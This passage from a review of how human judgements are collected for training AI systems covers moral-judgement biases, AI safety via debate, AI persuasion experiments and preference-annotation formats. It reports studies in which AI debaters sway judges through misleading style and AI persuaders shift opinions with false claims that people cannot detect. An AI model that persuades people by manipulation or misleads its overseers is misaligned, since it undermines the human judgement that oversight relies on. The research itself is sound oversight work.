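The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, under which causing a death as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means is not. Their judgements of the cases had varied with the order, and they then accepted principles that fit those judgements. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium as a practical method, because two people with the same values could both reach equilibrium and still disagree if they started with different examples.

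In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce bias by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither the effect of the order in which cases were presented nor a framing effect in which people judge the same outcomes differently when a question mentions lives saved instead of lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems were affected as much as anyone else.

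In the Julie and Mark study, Paxton and his colleagues gave people time and a specific argument to evaluate, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave people time and general advice. Being told to consider other descriptions helps much less than seeing one. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this explains their different results, but it fits the evidence on gambles, where people chose far better when someone had already lined up the outcomes.

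### Reversing the question

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, writing about human enhancement, proposed a question designed to expose status quo bias (an irrational preference for things as they are). They called it the reversal test. Suppose someone says that making people more intelligent would be bad because they would invent more dangerous weapons. The test is to ask her whether making people less intelligent would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and she needs to explain why.

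She may have an explanation. People have adapted to their present circumstances, changing them takes money or effort, and a large change in either direction could be risky. The present amount can also be the right one, as when either more or less salt would make a soup worse. The test moves the burden of proof to her and gives a reason to suspect bias if she has no explanation, but it doesn't prove that she is biased.

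Bostrom and Ord added a second version to deal with these replies. In it, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can prevent this with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. If it would be wrong to undo the treatment then, there is a strong initial case that the higher level is better, and that people should want it even if there had never been a chemical.

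The double reversal test makes the higher level the outcome if nobody acts, so any attachment to the status quo now favours the higher level. But in the story people reach that level without doing anything more, while in reality they would have to develop the treatment and persuade people to take it. The philosopher Christian Weidemann has objected that these burdens of transition may be exactly what one needs to weigh.

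Unlike the experiments above, the reversal test is an argument, and Bostrom and Ord's case for it doesn't depend on how many people change their answers. A developer can use it as a simple check on a direct question. If an annotator says an AI system should not give more medical detail, the developer could also ask whether it should give less. An annotator who answers "no" to both hasn't made an error, but the developer then knows to ask for a reason.

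The reversal test assumes that options should be judged by their overall consequences, with no special weight given to the present state. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism under which people have reason to cherish valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Someone who thinks this way about a cathedral, or about human nature, will fail the test because of her values, and her answer can be called a bias only if those values are rejected.

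### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The same difficulty is greater for a question based on the veil of ignorance. In his theory of justice, John Rawls used this idea to argue that fair principles for a society are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in it, and so couldn't favour themselves. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the idea to particular moral decisions in seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total. The researchers preregistered four of the experiments, recording their plans in advance.

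In the footbridge case, for example, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved and said what they would want the decision-maker to do. They would have a five in six chance of living if she pushed the man and a one in six chance if she did nothing. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and they approved of pushing the man more often than people who had judged only that version. This kind of question had similar effects on a decision about scarce medical care, a policy for self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity.

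Imagining an equal chance of being each person seems to have changed people's later judgements. Huang and her colleagues tested several other explanations and found that the effect wasn't simply due to people repeating their first answer, thinking about probabilities, or imagining other people's points of view in general.

Whether the veil improved people's answers depends on the standard used to judge them. Huang and her colleagues present the question as an aid to impartial thinking, and under most moral theories people should not bend the rules in their own favour. Someone deciding how self-driving cars should behave may picture herself as the passenger. A donor may prefer a charity because it is close to home. In such cases the veil removes information that could bias the answer, much as names cannot bias a manager's criteria if he sets the criteria before seeing any names.

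The footbridge case is different, because participants in the ordinary version are not among the six people. They have no position of their own to forget. The veil must be affecting their answers in some other way, and a little algebra shows what that could be. Let u₁ to u₆ stand for how well each of the six people fares under an option. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them can expect

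(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅ + u₆) / 6

The option with the highest expected value is always the one with the highest total. Utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce the most good overall, recommends that same option. So a person who answers the veil question by following her own interests will give a utilitarian answer, whatever she thinks about the morality of pushing someone off a bridge. The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism.

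Rawls drew a different conclusion from the veil. He didn't let people behind it assume they had an equal chance of every position, and he argued they would protect whoever ends up worst off. In the footbridge case that rule gives no reason to push, since someone dies either way. He also objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and so ignores that the losses and gains fall on different people. The man on the bridge gets nothing in return for his death. The veil question makes this easy to overlook, because everyone who answers it imagines a gamble on their own life.

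A utilitarian can reply that the direct question makes it easy to ignore the five people on the track, because pushing the man is so vivid, and that the veil only draws attention to them. Paxton and his colleagues' other experiment seems to support this. Some people took the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, before judging moral dilemmas, and this led them to make more utilitarian judgements. If careful thinking leads people towards utilitarian answers, perhaps the answers to the direct question were the biased ones.

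That inference is weaker than it looks, because in the usual dilemmas the utilitarian answer is also the less intuitive one, so a person who distrusts her first reaction will tend to choose it for that reason alone. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012) separated the two properties by including cases where the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as telling a harmless lie to spare someone pain. The differences they found in brain activity depended mostly on whether a judgement was intuitive, and much less on whether it was utilitarian. Utilitarian answers to the usual dilemmas also don't always come from concern for everyone's good. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several also tended to give less to charity and to score higher on a measure of psychopathy.

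A researcher could test how strongly the veil question favors one moral theory by comparing it with a question based on a rival theory. Before judging the footbridge case, one group would imagine having an equal chance of being each of the six people. A second group would imagine explaining the decision to the man on the bridge and consider whether he could reasonably object, a question in the spirit of T. M. Scanlon's theory of what people owe to each other. A third group would answer directly. If the veil question raised approval of pushing the man and the Scanlon-style question lowered it, the result would resemble that of the Osnabrück experiment, in which Savage's and Allais's arguments moved people in opposite directions. A developer who used only one of the two questions would be choosing a moral theory for the annotators, even if they all sincerely endorsed their answers.

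## Arguments supplied by AI systems

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the arguments. A developer could instead have an AI system write an argument S for every question that annotators answer. This costs little, and the arguments may include facts about medicine or law that the annotators don't know. But if the developer trains the system to convince people, it learns to use whatever persuades them most, whether or not it is a good reason.

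In the street example, an argument for the plan improved the resident's answer only if it raised her rating by less than 30 points. A system rewarded for raising her rating would be rewarded for larger increases too.

### Debate, step by step

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. In the holiday example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a traveller asks where to go, and one system answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". The debate could end there if she could choose reliably between them. She cannot yet do so, and the systems argue about her passport until the one arguing for Alaska has no answer to the point about expedited service. The traveller reads the transcript and picks as the winner the system that gave her the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the developer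 trains both systems on the results of many such debates, much as developers train systems to play Go.

Training should change how the systems argue. Once Bali's advocate has learned the reply about expedited passports, the passport objection no longer wins, and Alaska's advocate has to find a better one. If every objection to Bali has a good reply, arguing for Alaska is a losing strategy, and both systems should learn to answer "Bali". For this reason, Irving and Askell expected ties to be common among strong debaters. They hypothesized that when both sides give the arguments that most convince the judge, the debate produces a true and useful answer.

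This depends on false claims being easier to refute than to defend. That is plausible for the claim about the passport, since the traveller can look up how long the expedited service takes. But in another version of the debate, Bali's advocate tells her that she would rather be too hot than too cold, which she can't look up. If she has never thought about it, she may agree because it sounds right, and the debate will have helped create the preference it was supposed to find.

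### The threshold for judges

Irving and Askell guessed that debate amplifies a judge's strengths if she is above some threshold of ability, and her weaknesses if she is below it. A small calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose a debate comes down to five separate points, and the judge sides with whoever wins most of them. If she decides each point correctly 60% of the time, she picks the right side 68% of the time, but if she decides each point correctly only 40% of the time, she picks the right side 32% of the time. With 25 points, these figures become 85% and 15%. The threshold here is 50% accuracy on each point, and adding points raises the overall accuracy of judges above it and lowers that of judges below it.

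The calculation treats each point as a separate chance to be right or wrong, but in a real debate a single misunderstanding can decide the outcome, and skilled debaters choose the points they expect to win. Irving and Askell gave two ways the idea could fail. The range of ability in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms could be very wide. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

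Their informal trials didn't settle the matter. In one game, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also have caught the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to lie quickly, though an AI system might not. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the lying expert because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what she was thinking, so never corrected her.

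### Stories the judges couldn't read

The first larger experiments used questions about long texts that the judges couldn't read. The researchers knew the right answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both didn't help the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about as well with the arguments as without them.

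Longer debates produced better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The texts were science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations that the software verified as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. In a second version, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. This version resembles a question that includes only one argument.

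Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would presumably obscure it better. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

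*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate between AI systems. The researchers also made the systems more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. This is the best experimental support for Irving and Askell's hypothesis, because it suggests that persuasive skill can help judges reach accurate verdicts when AI systems argue against each other.

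The stories were a favourable test, though, because each had a correct answer in the text, the debaters could quote the passage, and the judges had no reason to want either answer to be true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and reports that debate does not consistently beat asking judges directly when the debaters have no text that the judges cannot see.

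### Judges who already have an opinion

Annotators usually have a view on a contested claim before they hear any arguments. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, a judge questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

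Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing the arguments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The percentages of correct answers in the two studies were as follows:

| | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser | Before a debate | After a debate |
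|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Among the sceptics, a single adviser helped nearly as much, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically reliable. In the newer study, the group that read debates started at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more mistakes to correct than the group with a single adviser. It finished only moderately above 50%.

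Rahman and colleagues also published enough detail to calculate how often a changed answer was a better one. With a single adviser, judges changed their answer in 164 of 448 sessions, and 79 of these changes (48%) were from wrong to right. After debates, they changed their answer in 117 of 448 sessions, and 74 of these changes (63%) were from wrong to right. A developer who knew only that an annotator had changed her mind after hearing one AI adviser therefore could not tell whether she had become more accurate. A change after a debate would be weak evidence of improvement, since more than a third of those changes were for the worse.

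These results provide only indirect evidence about the threshold idea, because neither study sorted its human judges by ability. Carro and colleagues came closest to showing amplification when they used AI systems as judges and instructed them to hold either true or false general beliefs. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. An instruction to believe something false is also quite different from a lack of ability, and people may not respond to debates as these systems do.

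### Reasons about ordinary situations

AI-written arguments can also make people's judgements worse on subjects they already understand. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for this answer (a bedroom is private) and one against it (people often share a home). Neither argument added a fact about the person in the question.

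Participants saw a reason for the answer, a reason against it, or both. An earlier group had rated the same answers without any reasons. Half of the questions were about social situations and half about general common sense:

| | No reasons | Reason for | Reason against | Both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, right answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
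| Common-sense questions, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Common-sense questions, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Every combination of reasons narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. On social questions, the gap was 1.77 points without reasons and 0.97 with reasons both for and against. Reasons against an answer lowered its rating, and reasons for a wrong answer raised it. Unexpectedly, reasons for a right answer also lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is only plausible.

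Different people gave the ratings without reasons, so some of the differences could come from the samples. Still, the contrast with the science-fiction stories makes sense. Judges who couldn't read a story knew almost nothing about it, so a debater could tell them a lot. Most people know enough about bedrooms to answer without help, and a clever objection can only make them less sure. Questions about values involve both things people know little about and things they already know well. An annotator may know little about the risks of a drug but a lot about how much pain she would accept to avoid them. An AI argument could improve her view of the risks while making her less sure how much pain she would accept.

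### Opinions on public policy

Questions about public policy are closer to questions about values, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political:

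| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the positions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could then practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

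In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence, so the AI's advantage extended beyond rating scales to actual donations.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims, and tracked the number of accurate claims less closely. People also couldn't tell which claims to discount.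 Their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The ten policies have no answer key, so the experiments can't show whether anyone's opinion became better or worse. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, an annotator can change her opinion a lot for reasons she would reject if she knew they were false.

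Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers point out that if people had only been trying to please them, even the AI's effect would probably have vanished. The effects may have shrunk because people returned to their real opinions once the pressure was gone, or because they forgot facts that had properly changed their minds. Either way, a developer who recorded their answers right after the conversation would have trained a system on opinions that mostly didn't last.

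### Debates about values

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) moved debate from factual questions to subjective and moral ones, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. The researchers recorded which side each model favoured (one put duty above retributive justice, for example), then had it argue before judges whose assigned personas tended to hold the opposite view.

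A model's tendency to argue better for the side it favours could be an advantage on a factual question, provided that the model usually favours the truth. On a moral question, it may make a debate unequal when both debaters are built from the same model, even if they have the same number of words. The annotator hears a stronger case for the side the model favours and may sincerely adopt that side. A developer who then trains the next model on her answers would be training it on the first model's opinions, which her approval would seem to confirm.

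Researchers can't fix this by checking whether the winning answers are correct, because they have no list of correct moral answers. Irving and Askell recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and moving gradually to value-laden ones. This order is sensible, but success on the first kind of question doesn't guarantee success on the second. For example, a judge who is good at spotting when a story has been misquoted may have no special skill at deciding how much weight duty deserves.

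### Arguments on both sides

The experiments with single advisers are fairly strong evidence for including an opponent. In four of the studies above, judges gave more correct answers after a debate than after hearing one side, although Michael and colleagues found this only with human debaters.

Arguments for both answers help less when neither replies to the other. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was right most of the time. For each person, the chatbot's own answer was right on three questions out of four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

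Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be reliable. Always accepting the chatbot's answer would have scored 75%. The arguments made people follow the chatbot less, and those who read them were right more often when it was wrong. But the probabilities they gave for their answers were further from the truth on average. Seeing both sides seems to have made people more doubtful of the chatbot in general, which helps on the questions it gets wrong but makes them less accurate on the rest.

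### Limits on style

A debater can win by style even against an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side's later speeches used a style meant to exploit a bias: they leaned on information the reader had seen early, reasoned fallaciously, used professional jargon or ran longer. That side was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, and neither side could invent facts.

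On average, a style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people judged each style for any single estimate to be reliable. The experiment shows that style can sway people even when an opponent replies. It does not show how much style matters in a typical debate, because Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

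Warning judges about biased style might help. Only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used it, and those participants sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more inclined to call a side biased after voting against it.

Developers can control some features of style directly. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, so neither side could win by writing more. Limiting an AI to human length and speed reduced its effect on policy opinions by 4.2 points, but it was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. A word limit also applies equally to true and false claims, so it reduces how far an argument can shift opinions without making the shift more likely to be in the right direction.

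Developers can also control speaking order. In the detective debates, 63% of judges were right when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so some stories may just have been harder. Having both debaters write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, removes most of any effect of order, and showing the speeches in different orders to different annotators would balance out the rest.

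### Facts a judge can check

Irving and Askell thought that a debate could be useful only if the judge could check something. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, nothing they say can help her. In the experiments with stories, certified quotations gave the judge something to check. In the detective debates, people who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The researchers didn't assign anyone to look at physical evidence, so the difference may have arisen because more careful readers both noticed it and judged better, or because it was more helpful in the easier stories.

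In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Being able to look things up is therefore not enough to protect people from wrong answers, since a person who searches for support for a claim will often find some. A certified quotation is different because an opponent has a motive to produce a quotation that contradicts it.

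After checking every fact, the traveller still has to decide whether a beach is worth the longer flight. A debate could help her resolve everything except that judgement. The developer would then know that her answer depended on her own priorities and not on a mistake about passports.

### Better judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train unusually good judges. They drew on forecasting, where some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and where brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. The debate experiments provide tentative evidence that this could work. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate so they could learn from their mistakes, and Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the best 21. But neither study compared these judges with untrained ones on the same debates,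 so it is unclear how much of the high accuracy came from training.

Judges are harder to choose for questions about values. Forecasters improve because they find out when they were wrong, but people making moral judgements get no such feedback. Khan and colleagues selected judges without using the right answers, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. This is reasonable for questions about what happened in a story. For moral questions, selecting for agreement would remove people with unusual values, and selecting for good explanations would favour people whose reasons are easy to put into words.

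Using several judges raises the same issue. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people who had read debates, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in their study. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting works here because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If annotators disagree about how much duty matters, their differences may not be mistakes, and a vote would only identify the more common view among the people the developer happened to recruit.

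## Question formats used to train AI systems

The standard format is still a direct comparison of two AI replies, and annotators rarely hear a debate before they answer. Researchers have also tried longer formats, up to a fifteen-minute interview about what the person values.

As an invented example, suppose that a user dislikes her sister's wedding dress, her sister has asked for her opinion, and she wants an AI system to tell her what to say. Reply A suggests a gentle but honest answer, and reply B suggests a compliment. Six formats would handle this case as follows:

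| Format | Sample question | Record | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which reply is better, A or B? | A, B or "equal" | The developer fits a reward model to the choices |
| Numerical rating | How good is reply A, from 1 to 7? | A number for each reply | The reward model learns to predict the number |
| Comparison with a written rationale | Which reply is better, and why? | A choice and a few sentences | The choice trains the reward model, and the reasons can add to the training data |
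| Comparison after an AI critique | An AI reviewer objects that reply B recommends a lie. Which reply is better? | A choice | The same as for an ordinary comparison |
| Open-ended interview | When, if ever, should an AI system recommend a white lie? | A transcript | An AI system reads the transcript and predicts the person's judgements |
| Question about values | What should an AI system pay attention to when it answers this user? | A description of a value, and votes on which values are wiser | Annotators or an AI system can score replies by how well they follow the value |

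Ordinary comparisons and ratings are direct preference questions. Formats that ask for a rationale or critique are reasoning-targeted. Interviews and questions about values ask for general views, which someone must then apply to particular replies.

### What the answers cost

The cost of a question format depends on how many answers it needs as well as the price of each one. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same replies, five for each of about 5,200 instructions. Comparing every pair of five replies takes ten answers, twice as many as rating each reply once.

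The researchers collected most of their annotations from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than from people. They paid $150 for about 24,600 of the model's ratings and $600 for about 46,500 comparisons, or roughly 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. They asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed.

Palta and colleagues spent $1,000 on the 3,000 human ratings in their main study of plausibility, or about 33 cents each, and Ghafouri and colleagues budgeted 50 cents per rating. These prices are 50 to 80 times what Bansal and colleagues paid to use GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023.

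Writing a rationale or reading an AI critique makes each rating take longer. A five-minute interview at $12 an hour costs $1, the same as two 50-cent ratings. But each rating applies to only one reply, while an interview can help predict a person's judgements of many replies, so it may cost less overall if the predictions are good.

### From a changed share to a changed score

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens to a reward model when a new format changes people's answers. If a share p of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is

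r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 75% of annotators choose the honest reply about the wedding dress when they answer directly, but only 60% do so after giving reasons. The gap falls from ln(3) = 1.10 to ln(1.5) = 0.41. Most annotators still prefer A, but its lead in the reward model has shrunk by nearly two thirds.

A's smaller lead over B can change what the system learns to say. Suppose a third reply, C, avoids the question by asking about the wedding plans, and other comparisons put its score 0.7 above B's. A scores highest when the direct answers are used, but C scores highest when the answers given after reasons are used, so training then pushes the system towards changing the subject.

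Mixing the two formats doesn't solve the problem. If half of the answers came from each, 67.5% would favour A and the gap would be 0.73, but these figures wouldn't describe the answers from either format.

Conflicting answers can also have less predictable effects. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and AI systems prepared preference data together, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features, such as how the text was formatted. Writing a description of the relevant preference for each pair before annotation helped. This makes the answers more consistent, but their accuracy depends on how the person writing the description decides between values such as honesty and kindness.

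### Ratings against comparisons

To find out how often the two most common formats disagree, Bansal and colleagues turned people's ratings into comparisons, so that a reply with a 5 beat a reply with a 4. They then checked the results against people's direct comparisons of the same 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 better | Comparison: reply 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
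| Reply 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Reply 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Much of the disagreement could be noise. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three other people, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree about 63% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to have the same people answer each question twice and see how often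 they disagreed with themselves.

Bansal and colleagues think comparing replies and rating them lead people to focus on different qualities. In one of their examples, people who compared two replies chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser reply down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, with raters favouring density, so these examples don't establish a general rule.

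The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, the language model Alpaca-7B wrote 64 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges then decided how often these replies beat those of a reference model. The table shows the increase in the win rate, in percentage points, over Alpaca-7B without a reward model:

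| Reward model trained on | Judges compared replies | Judges rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The comparison data looked about twice as useful as the ratings when the judges made comparisons, but only about equally useful when the judges gave ratings. The study measured accuracy only by agreement with one format or the other, so it can't show which judges were right.

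Developers have long since replaced the models behind this result, but the problem it exposed doesn't depend on them. A system trained on answers to direct questions has an advantage if a developer evaluates it by asking people direct questions. For the same reason, a test of reasoning-targeted questions could be unfair to that system.

### Rewording the question or training the annotator

A more recent set of experiments changed the wording but kept the task the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Participants had learned how the vehicle scores points. In a simple version, it loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers treated this scoring system as the correct answer, which an AI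 system had to work out from people's choices alone.

Even someone who knows the scoring can compare two paths by asking either which earned more points or which showed better decisions. The researchers illustrate the difference with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way. Similarly, a vehicle on the grid might pick up a few coins while driving away from its destination. A developer who assumes that annotators are counting points will misread the answers of those who are judging decisions.

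The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which moved their answers slightly but reliably towards counting points. A third wording, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", made no reliable difference. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a harder version, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, this wording reliably moved answers towards judging the decisions. Researchers can't assume that a question will have the effect they designed it to have.

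Training the annotators worked better than rewording the question. Groups of ten learned to calculate either the points scored or how much bad decisions lost, and practised with feedback. Both groups then answered much more as the researchers intended. Other groups had the same training and then judged a new game with different scoring. The training in counting points still had an effect, but the training in judging decisions did not. The researchers suspect that the training in judging decisions was too tiring, and note that untrained people already tended to judge decisions, which left less room for improvement.

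Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the correct scoring, so they could also test whether answers that matched the developer's assumption more closely produced a better AI system. They fitted a reward function to the answers and tested how well a vehicle would drive if it followed that function. Closer-matching answers mostly led to better driving. However, training people to count points made the driving worse when they judged the game they had trained on, even though their answers matched the assumption more closely. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering a reward function from such answers.

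The researchers say their methods change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This is plausible for a game whose scoring people have just learned, but harder to assume in the wedding dress example, because asking "Which reply is more honest?" could make an annotator care more about honesty. The experiments also apply only indirectly to chatbots, since annotators usually judge one reply at a time, which mostly removes the difference between counting points and judging decisions.

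### Reasons as extra data

A comparison records which reply an annotator chose but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how this can mislead a reward model. The annotator may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model receives only her choice, and it may learn to favour longer or more polite replies. If the honest reply about the dress is also the longer one, her choice doesn't show whether she preferred it for its honesty or its length. A written reason could show this, although the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can write convincing reasons for choices they never made.

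*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether adding reasons to the training data improves the results. Three annotators compared the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons raised how often they preferred a system's behaviour from 33.1% to 65.4% in one configuration and from 23.1% to 66.6% in another.

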